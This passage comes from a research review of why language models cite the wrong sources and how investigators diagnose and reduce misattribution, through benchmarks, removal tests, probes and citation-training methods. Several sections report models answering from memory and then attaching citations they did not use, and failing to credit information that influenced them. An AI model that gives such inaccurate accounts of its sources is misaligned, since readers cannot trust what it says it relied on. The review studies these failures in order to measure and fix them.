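The latest models make a subtler mistake, which is to call a paper a near match for a question that differs from it in important ways. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) took questions that published papers had answered and changed either one core part or two or more. It then asked three recent models, Astra, Luna and Sonnet, which existing paper answers the new question. When only one part had changed, the models were mostly right to call a paper a near match. With larger changes they were mostly wrong, and 109 of their 138 wrong claims were about the original paper. When that paper differed from the new question in several core parts, the models called it a near match 48% of the time, compared with 6% for other papers.

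Such an answer names a real paper on the right subject but credits it with a result it doesn't contain. Reading the paper reveals the error. When the models checked the papers one at a time, they rejected most of their own overstated claims.

### Declining to answer or naming the wrong paper

A model that can't recall a source can decline to name one. *Abstention vs. Hallucination* (Tilwani, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) introduces REASONS, a benchmark that measures how often models do this. It has 12,723 citing sentences from papers in 12 fields. One task is to name a paper's authors from its title, and the other is to name the cited paper from a citing sentence. The model can abstain by answering "PASS".

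The reported abstention rate is the share of all questions that the model declines to answer. The hallucination rate is the share of the answers it does give that don't match the answer key.

Models had more trouble naming the paper than naming its authors. Given only the citing sentence, models of GPT-4's generation declined to answer nearly 90% of the time. When models did name a paper, their error rate was often above 70%. How many wrong papers a user gets at that error rate depends on how often the model declines to answer. Out of 100 questions, a model that declines 90 and gets seven of the other ten wrong gives the user seven wrong papers and three right ones, while a model that answers all 100 with the same error rate gives 70 wrong papers and 30 right ones.

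Which model is better depends on whether the user checks its suggestions. Someone who checks every one may prefer the second model because it finds ten times as many papers. But at those odds, guessing is worthwhile only if a wrong paper does the user less than about 43% as much harm as a right one does good. Someone who pastes the references into a manuscript without reading them should prefer the first model.

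Passing is often the only sensible response in REASONS, because Tilwani and colleagues deliberately kept sentences that are fragmentary or hard to interpret. The example they print describes a network with "seven convolutional layers and six ReLU blocks", and nothing in it points to the paper it cites, which is about sharpening images. CiteME's curators rejected such excerpts. They found that only 21% of the excerpts they examined from four older datasets gave a reader a reasonable chance of identifying the cited paper.

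The exact figures in REASONS call for caution. Three experts reviewed 500 answers in which the model didn't abstain, and the text says that 330 were wrong, but the paper's error rates for each model imply about 268. The models, which include GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, are also old. The advice to report abstentions and errors together probably holds up, and it applies to AttriBench too. GPT-5.1 abstained on only 13% of the quotations there, far too few for a model that was wrong about most of the rest.

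### Invented references and real but wrong ones

The hallucination rate in REASONS counts an invented paper and a real but wrong one as the same error. *CiteCheck* (2026), a system for detecting bad references, also treats them alike, labeling both "major hallucination".

The early studies counted invented references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that in 2023 Walters and Wilder checked 636 references from short literature reviews written by ChatGPT's models. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 had invented 18%. Those rates don't measure how many of the real references supported the text.

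Invented references often contain real parts, which makes them hard to classify. According to *GhostCite* (2026), a model writing a reference combines names, venues and terms that are likely in the field, whether or not they belong together. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes "title drift", in which the model closely paraphrases a real paper's title. The study's software accepted a match only when title similarity exceeded 0.85, so with a slightly lower threshold, some papers classified as invented would count as real papers with misquoted titles. Evaluators should put these cases in a separate category.

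*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarizes a study by Ansari, who sorted by hand 100 fabricated citations in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Ansari classed 66 as total fabrications, 27 as references with some corrupted details, and four as "identifier hijacking", in which a reference carries another work's identifier. The sample included only citations already known to be fabricated, so it left out real papers that don't support the sentence citing them.

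Automatic counts can also be badly wrong. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the references in a set of AI survey papers were phantoms. The researchers then went back to the papers' source files and corrected the figure to about 0.14%. Nearly all the apparent phantoms came from mistakes in extracting and classifying the references.

None of these studies reports separately how often models answering from memory invent a source and how often they name a real but wrong one. *OpenBioRQ* comes closest. It checked for both errors, but in agents that could search, and most of them invented few sources. The share of invented sources is presumably higher without search, but how much higher is unknown for current models.

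### Training on documents with a known origin

Researchers can tell where an answer came from by controlling the training data. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues wrote 100,000 short documents containing facts about fictional people, such as where they studied or worked. Each fact appeared in only one document, and each document had an identifier made from the first three letters of its subjects' surnames. They trained a small model, TinyLlama 1.1B, on the documents with their identifiers. They then used half of the documents to teach it to answer questions and cite an identifier, and tested it on the other half.

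The position of the identifier made a large difference. When it appeared only once, at the start or end of a document, the model couldn't cite the test documents reliably. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the model had linked the identifier with the document as a whole rather than with each fact. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked better, as did putting it at the end and training the model to recite the rest of the document before citing it.

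With repeated identifiers, the model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly and ranked the right document first for 47.3% of those correct answers. Its conditional misattribution rate was therefore about 53%, and its joint score was about 42%. Surnames in the questions might have given the model a hint. With random eight-digit identifiers, it answered 95.9% correctly and cited the right document for 39.8% of those, so it kept most of its ability to cite the right source. The software allowed only identifiers that existed, so every wrong citation was to a real document.

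The method is a long way from practical use. Repeating the identifiers added about 80% to the training text and made the model worse at predicting ordinary writing. The model also needed to see each document several times, with its sentences in a different order each time. Documents with more facts were harder to cite. On the real web, where thousands of pages may contain the same fact, there is no single right identifier to learn.

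In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) also used invented material but didn't ask the models to name their sources. They wrote 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about things that don't exist and further trained nine open models on them. Each model then answered short questions about the articles. For each answer, a separate program trained for the task ranked the articles by how likely they were to be the source.

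The researchers included decoys to stop the program from simply matching topics. Each decoy had the same subject and style as an article, but the facts needed for the answer were missing or changed. The researchers also disguised some questions, for example by surrounding them with irrelevant text. The table shows how often a correct source was among the program's top ten, averaged over the nine models.

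| Form of the question | Best ordinary search method | Trained program |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 59.2% |
| Key words replaced | 39.1% | 44.4% |
| Asked indirectly | 12.0% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 52.2% |

An auditor who asked a plain question would find a correct source among ten candidates about three-quarters of the time. That helps narrow a search, but is much weaker than naming the source. The score also doesn't depend on whether the model's answer was right, so some failures on indirect questions may come from wrong answers that no article supports.

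Even a correct result doesn't prove that the article led to the answer. The models had trained on paraphrases of each article as well as the original, and the score accepts any version that contains the facts. Li and colleagues therefore treat a high rank as evidence that an article supports the answer, and warn that it doesn't prove the article caused it. The largest model had only 8 billion parameters, and the auditor had the complete list of invented articles. An outside auditor of a commercial model wouldn't have the training data to search and couldn't be sure that it contained the true source.

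## Finding the cause and reducing the failure

Grading shows that an answer credits the wrong source, but not why. The model may have answered from memory and added a citation afterwards. It may have used the right document and cited another, or combined two documents and cited only one. The remedy depends on the cause, which an investigator can often find by asking the question again with altered documents.

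### A diagnostic procedure

Suppose a model receives ten documents and correctly answers that unemployment was 4.2% in March. It cites document 3, which covers wages, but the figure is in document 7.

The investigator should first save the documents, prompt and settings, then repeat the question unchanged several times to see how much the answer varies. When Wallat and colleagues added or altered a single document, the model's original statement reappeared in only 63% to 70% of cases, so a single rerun is weak evidence. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) collect four answers each time they remove a piece of text. They count the text as influential if at most one of the four matches the original answer, and as not influential if at least three do. They don't score two-two splits.

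The investigator can then run five tests.

| Test | Result | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Ask without any documents | Still 4.2% | The model could have answered from memory, though it may not have |
| | No answer, or another figure | The figure probably came from the documents |
| Remove document 3, which the model cited | Still 4.2%, now citing document 7 | The model didn't need document 3 and is able to cite the right one |
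| | Still 4.2%, now citing another irrelevant document | The model attaches citations loosely |
| | A different answer | Document 3 affected the answer, perhaps by supplying a date |
| Remove document 7, which holds the answer | A different answer | The model relied on document 7 but credited document 3 |
| | Still 4.2% | The figure came from memory or from another copy |
| Swap the titles, authors and publishers of documents 3 and 7 | The citation moves to document 7 | The label attracted the citation |
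| | The citation stays on document 3 | The label probably isn't the cause |
| Ask for the exact sentence that gives the figure | A sentence from document 7 | The model can find the evidence but gave the wrong number or link for it |
| | A sentence from document 3 | The model misjudges what document 3 supports |
| | A sentence found in none of the documents | The model invented the quotation |

One precaution in removal tests is to look for copies of the fact and remove them together. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) marks every appearance of the relevant facts for 220 questions about long documents, and warns that repeated facts undermine tests built around a single correct location.

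The other precaution is to use a control, because removing any text can change an answer. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (2026), a study of agents that search a network of linked facts, compares removing the cited items with removing an equal number of uncited but plausible ones. In the unemployment example, the investigator would also remove an uncited document, such as document 5. In a worked example from *ProvenAI* (2026), the answer cited exactly the two documents it should have. Yet removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or its citations, while removing one of the cited documents had little effect.

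If the removals leave doubt about whether the answer came from memory, the investigator can change the figure in every document from 4.2% to 4.6%. An answer of 4.6% must then have come from the documents, and an answer of 4.2% from memory. *Cited but Unused* relies on this test, where an early version left document titles unedited and roughly doubled the apparent rate of answers from memory. The false value should also be believable. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers from memory was 4.6% when the false date was 2 to 5 years off, but 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. Even with a believable value, Qwen2.5-14B gave the false value, stated the true one and objected to the source in about a quarter of cases.

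For the quotation test, the investigator should search for the exact words, because a looser match, like the one Liu and colleagues used, will match even an invented quote to some passage. A genuine quote from document 7 shows that the model can find support when asked, but not that it used that sentence when it first answered.

If several agents share the work, the search for the cause should start with the agent that first wrote the claim. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a research agent that invented a procedure for Google's cloud software and cited real documentation that doesn't contain it. In another case, the agent writing the final report accurately repeated a research agent's unsupported claim and its links, so checking the report against the research agent's notes revealed no error.

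### Answering from memory and citing afterwards

Wallat and colleagues use the term "post-rationalization" for when a model answers from memory and then finds a document to cite. They suspected that a model might choose the document by matching words, and tested Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to cite supplied documents. It answered 1,444 real search questions, each with five Wikipedia passages.

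The researchers asked the model who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, and it answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages. They then added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, included it with the others and asked again. This time the model also cited the Nixon passage.

They repeated this with three kinds of passage, and counted only the cases in which the original statement reappeared.

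| Passage that received the extra words | Cases | Model cited it |
|---|---|---|
| Taken from an unrelated question | 936 | 12% |
| Judged relevant by the model but not cited | 476 | 57% |
| Cited for a different statement | 525 | 55% |

According to the paper's summary, up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, meaning that the model didn't rely on the cited document. But the 57% measures how often the model cited one kind of doctored passage, not how often its ordinary citations are unfaithful. In the *Rocky* example, the model kept its two original citations and added a bad one. Citing a doctored passage on the right topic is also a more understandable mistake than citing Nixon's speech.

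Some doctored passages may have been enough to produce the answer. Given only the doctored passage, the model repeated its statement 14% to 21% of the time, compared with 30% to 43% when given passages it had originally cited. The experiment is good evidence that matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but weaker evidence about whether the model answered from memory. A model that had read the answer in the right passage could also cite the doctored one because of the matching words.

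*Cited but Unused* measures memory more directly. Across six open models with up to 15 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims it could classify came from memory. The rate generally rose with size among the five Qwen models, but Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate of the six. Most answers in this setting therefore came from the documents, but the study doesn't show whether that holds for much larger models.

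An automatic support checker did no better than chance at telling which claims the model had made from memory. It failed to detect that the cited passages gave different values, which a better checker might have caught. The paper's explanation is that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, but that can't explain this result, because the researchers had removed the remembered value from every passage. With unaltered documents, even a perfect checker couldn't show whether the model had read a fact on the cited page or already knew it.

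### Leaving out one of several documents

When an answer depends on several documents, models often cite the one that states the answer and omit the one needed to find it. In the Kinshasa example, an investigator can remove the page that identifies Kinshasa as the capital. If the model no longer gives the date of the coup, it had been using that page without citing it. If it still gives the same date, it probably learned the capital in training.

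Lack of shared wording alone doesn't seem to cause the omission, since most of the models that Buchmann and Gurevych tested cited the right passage for yes-or-no questions. For most models except the GPT ones, citations became less accurate from the first in an answer to the last. A grader who can check only one citation in a long list will probably find more errors by checking the last.

### Author labels

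A label on a document can change which source a model cites even if the text stays the same. Abolghasemi (2026) tested this in *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems* with three models and 500 questions from each of two datasets. For each question, one of the supplied documents contained the answer. Every document carried a label naming either a human or a language model as its author.

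The table shows results for one dataset, Natural Questions, in the case where people wrote the document containing the answer and a language model rewrote the others. The models saw the documents once with the true labels and once with all the labels reversed.

| Model | Right document cited, labeled human | Right document cited, labeled AI | Correct answers, labeled human | Correct answers, labeled AI |
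|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 77.8% | 70.2% | 77.4% | 77.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.8% | 69.2% | 79.0% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4 | 72.2% | 65.0% | 77.6% | 75.8% |

Reversing the labels made the models cite the right document 7 to 9 percentage points less often, while their accuracy fell by less than 3 points. Some answers must therefore have kept the right content but no longer cited the right document. On the other dataset, the difference in correct citations was 9 to 18 points.

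The models also favored the "human" label when a language model had written the document with the answer. To rule out writing style as the cause, *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the study, changed only the labels on one set of documents, and the preference remained.

These models are old, and web pages seldom carry such blunt labels. But web pages do name authors and publishers, so the diagnostic procedure swaps those names. Layout may matter too. *CITECHOICE* (2026) tests this by restructuring documents without adding facts, and discards any pair of versions that fails one of seven checks. Swap tests need similar care, because if a rewrite also makes the evidence clearer, the test no longer isolates the effect of presentation.

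### Reading the source from a model's internal states

With an open model, researchers can also examine its hidden states, the numbers it computes at each layer as it writes. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether an answer came from memory or from the supplied text.

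AttriWiki is a dataset built from Wikipedia passages, with about 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models. Researchers first checked whether a model could name a person, place or thing without seeing the passage. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage, so that the answer had to come from memory. Otherwise, they left the name in, so that the answer had to come from the text.

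The probes achieved macro-F1 scores of up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect and memory and text count equally. Classifiers given only the wording of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.67, so clues in the wording explain some, but not most, of the probes' success.

The probes scored lower on harder tests. The most reliable probe scored 0.72 when an unrelated paragraph happened to contain the answer, and the probes scored 0.77 to 0.81 when the text contradicted the model's memory. These conditions are closer to a real citation dispute, in which the model's memory and several documents may all contain an answer.

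The study also compared the source a model used with the source it needed. When the paragraph was irrelevant and the model needed its memory, relying on the paragraph raised the risk of a wrong answer by up to about 70%. When the model needed the paragraph, relying on memory raised the risk by about 30%. Both figures are relative increases in the risk of getting the content wrong, not the citation. They may overstate the effect of using the wrong source, because a difficult question could cause both the mismatch and the error.

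*Cited but Unused* is less optimistic about detectors. Its best signal compares how probable the disputed word is with and without the documents. On average, the signal ranked a remembered claim above one taken from the documents 79% of the time, where chance is 50%. The paper argues that the signal reflects what the model knew rather than what it used. Brink and colleagues' probe doesn't have quite the same weakness, because it traced 87% of answers to the paragraph when the model knew the fact and the paragraph also gave it. But nobody knows which source the model used in those cases, so the 87% figure doesn't show that the probe was right.

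Even a fairly good detector gives many false alarms if few claims come from memory. Suppose 80 of 1,000 claims come from memory, and a detector catches 75% of them while wrongly flagging 25% of the rest. It would flag 60 remembered claims and 230 others, so only about one flag in five would be right. This kind of probe also can't identify the document the model relied on, and each model needs its own probe.

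### Selecting evidence before writing

One remedy is to have the model choose its evidence first and then write from it. In *C2-Cite*, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared several such methods with other remedies on Llama 3 8B. The table gives averages over the three datasets in the ALCE benchmark. The citation score combines citation recall and precision.

| Method | Citation score | Correctness |
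|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt with documents | 35.3 | 22.1 |
| Summarize the documents, then answer | 45.1 | 15.6 |
| Extract snippets, then answer | 48.5 | 11.6 |
| Select evidence, plan sentences, then write | 23.6 | 10.9 |
| Write a plan, then answer | 47.1 | 18.2 |
| Write, then find support and revise | 29.6 | 15.3 |
| Train on answers with citations (Front) | 50.3 | 20.7 |
| C2-Cite++ | 53.2 | 24.3 |

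Condensing the documents improved citations but led to many fewer correct answers, probably because the shorter text left out information the questions asked about. The method closest to choosing evidence first did worse than a plain prompt on both correctness and citations. That may be due more to an 8-billion-parameter model's limited ability to follow a three-step procedure than to a flaw in the idea. Yu and colleagues also ran the rival methods themselves, and their own system scored best. The separate averages for correctness and citations don't show how many correct answers had a wrong citation.

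Selecting evidence before writing is meant to ensure that the cited sources support the answer. It could also help show which documents the model relied on if the system then hid all the others, but the model could still draw on its memory. The model also may not cite every document it selects. Command R+ chooses which documents to cite before it writes, yet in 522 of its answers to Wallat and colleagues' questions, it cited fewer than it had chosen. Buchmann and Gurevych add that these methods are slow because they call the model several times.

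### Looking up sources after writing

A system can instead write the answer first and search for sources afterwards. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared this approach with citing during writing, mostly using Llama 3.1 8B. On ALCE, the most elaborate method that searched afterwards gave 75% of the expected citations, against 37% for the most elaborate method that cited while writing. It also scored higher on citation correctness, 42% against 21%. On a set of scientific papers, the two approaches were about equal.

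Human reviewers slightly preferred looking sources up after writing to citing them while writing. They found invented or out-of-set citations in 37% of outputs when sources were looked up afterward and 41% when they were cited during writing. Giving the system a search tool made a bigger difference than the timing of citations. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, it raised the citation correctness of a model that cited while writing from 27% to 77%.

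Some of the paper's figures are hard to interpret. On FEVER, it reports that citing while writing reached 94% correctness but covered only 27% of the expected citations. The paper defines correctness as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it defines recall and coverage almost identically. If recall and coverage are the same, 27% coverage would limit correctness to 43%, even with perfect precision.

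The results also conflict with Yu and colleagues' table, in which writing the answer first and then finding support for it did worse than a plain prompt. The two studies appear to have tested the same method on ALCE with models of the same size, so whether the method works probably depends on details of the set-up. Developers should test it on their own documents before adopting it.

Looking sources up afterwards can find support but can't reveal reliance, and the extra step takes time.

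### Combining three ways of choosing a citation

Buchmann and Gurevych's system, Citention, keeps the model's own citations but combines them with two other signals. It works in four steps:

1. The model writes an answer with citations, and the software records how probable each citation was.
2. The software measures how much attention the model paid to each document while writing, which means how heavily its internal calculations weighted that document's words.
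3. A search tool ranks the documents by how well they match the question and answer.
4. A formula with learned weights combines the scores, and the system cites the highest-scoring documents.

Across six models, the full combination improved on the models' own citations by at least 5% on average. The gain is relative, so a 5% improvement would raise a score of 60 to 63. The combination helped in every pairing of model and dataset except one.

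Attention was a good signal when the answer closely followed the text, but a poor one for yes-or-no answers. Search was better at finding the earlier documents in a chain, because it could use the wording of the question. On two other datasets with longer answers, attention alone beat the models' own citations by at least 10% on average, and adding the other signals didn't improve on the best single method.

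Citention needs access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models. It also needs training data to set the weights and usually an extra pass through the model. For models that write out their reasoning, Buchmann and Gurevych had to exclude the reasoning from the attention scores because including it made the scores worse.

The system tries to identify documents that support the answer. One of its attention methods learns to predict the effect of removing a document, which is an estimate of how much the model relied on it. But the final score combines this estimate with signals that don't measure reliance, so a high-scoring document may not have influenced the answer.

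### Training a model to quote better evidence

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that reads page images, to quote the evidence for its answers. The training needs questions with known answers, but nobody has to mark where the evidence is. For each of 1,584 questions, the model wrote eight responses, and software matched their quotes to regions of the document. A judge then saw the question, the correct answer, the model's answer and images of those regions. It graded the answer (*a*), the relevance of the evidence (*e*₁) and how completely the evidence covered the answer (*e*₂), each from 0 to 5. The reward was

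*r* = (*a* ÷ 5) × (*e*₁ + *e*₂) ÷ 10

A perfect answer gets a reward of 0.3 if its evidence grades are 2 and 1, and 0.8 if both grades are 4. An answer graded 0 gets a reward of 0, no matter how good its evidence is. The training made responses with above-average rewards more likely.

The joint score, strict attributed accuracy, rose from 22.4% to 33.8%, and the conditional misattribution rate fell from 41.2% to 28.4%, so the share of responses with a good answer must have risen from about 38% to 47%. Misattributions therefore fell only from about 16% to 13% of all responses. If the share of good answers had stayed at 38%, the joint score would have reached only about 27%, so more than half of its gain came from better answers.

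The main drawback is that the trained model gives more than twice as many citations, and they are less precise. When Liu and colleagues cut its citations back to the earlier number, it no longer found more of the marked evidence than before. Some of the added citations were useful, though. On questions where the trained model cited more regions, an independent judge's average relevance score rose from 52.3 to 60.1 out of 100.

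This remedy also targets whether the quoted text supports the answer, since the reward doesn't depend on whether the model used that text. Liu and colleagues trained only one model, once. They also found that low similarity between a quote and the matched region could be used to flag quotes that may be invented.

### When training for citations makes answers worse

Yu and colleagues report that training a model to cite can reduce the accuracy of its answers. They trained Llama 3 8B on the same data with and without citations, and the version trained with citations gave fewer correct answers. They suggest that the numbered markers draw attention away from the content and disrupt writing patterns the model learned earlier. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it.

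Front, an earlier training method, had uneven effects on correctness. Compared with a plain prompt, it raised correctness from 38.6 to 42.8 on ASQA, where the model writes a short summary from several passages. On QAMPARI, where each question has many answers, correctness fell from 18.6 to 9.5.

C2-Cite is designed to avoid this loop by tying each citation marker to the content of its document. An ordinary model treats "[3]" as a generic symbol. C2-Cite replaces the symbol's internal representation with the average of the representations of the words in document 3. As the model writes, one component determines whether a citation should come next, and another selects the document whose representation fits best.

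The strongest version, C2-Cite++, had the best average for both citations and correctness. Its correctness score was 24.3, a relative gain of 17.4% over Front's 20.7. On QAMPARI it scored 13.8, better than Front but still well below the plain prompt, so developers should measure accuracy before and after citation training on each type of question they expect. C2-Cite looks for a document that matches the text, so it too is designed to improve support and doesn't test whether the model relied on that document.

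### Training a model to report what it used

Zhou and colleagues' method, CREDIT, is the only remedy here designed to reveal what information a model relied on. It trains the model to end its answer with a line naming that information, or "none". The information can be a user's suggestion, a retrieved passage, the output of a software tool or another AI's answer.

The training labels come from the model's own behavior. The researchers remove a piece of information, collect four new answers and apply the thresholds described earlier. They rewrite only the final line to match the result and train the model on the corrected response. If a user suggests an answer that the model would have given anyway, the correct final line is "none", even though the answer matches the suggestion.

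Zhou and colleagues score how well models credit the information that influenced them using balanced accuracy, which averages the share of influential information that a model credits and the share of non-influential information that it correctly leaves out. Guessing scores 0.50. Eleven leading commercial and open models scored 0.50 to 0.66 on users' suggestions. Nine of them credited only 1% to 31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini credited 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

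CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.86, and three other models reached 0.85 to 0.90. Qwen3-8B's accuracy hardly changed, falling from 59% to 57% when the suggestion was wrong and from 87% to 86% when it was right.

The task is harder than the 0.86 makes it look. A simple rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer matches it scores 0.76 to 0.89, mainly because models rarely give the suggested wrong answer on their own. The rule is useless when the answer and suggestion match, which is when a reader most needs help. On those answers, CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.77.

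The skill carried over only partly to new situations:

- On longer passages written to argue for a wrong answer, the score rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84.
- With two conflicting pieces of information, it rose from 0.64 to 0.75. When the influential piece was another AI's answer, the trained Qwen models credited it only 8% to 9% of the time.
- Training on users' suggestions alone lowered the score for tool outputs from 0.72 to 0.53, because the model learned to credit suggestions and little else.

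A model trained to acknowledge an influence in its reasoning scored 0.74 there but only 0.50 in its final answer, which is the part users see.

CREDIT doesn't check support, so a model could correctly report that it relied on a passage that is wrong. The word "none" means only that removing the information wouldn't have changed the answer; the model may still have taken it into account. Wallat and colleagues suggest a related label, "model memory", for statements that didn't come from a supplied document. A product could show this label next to a supporting link, so the reader could check the fact without assuming the model had found it there.

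Zhou and colleagues tested short answers with no more than three pieces of information, a much simpler task than tracing each sentence of a research report through dozens of pages. CREDIT produces its report in a single pass, while removal tests, which rerun the model with one piece of information removed at a time, need more reruns with every added source. Zhou and colleagues still recommend checking such reports with removal tests when the stakes are high.
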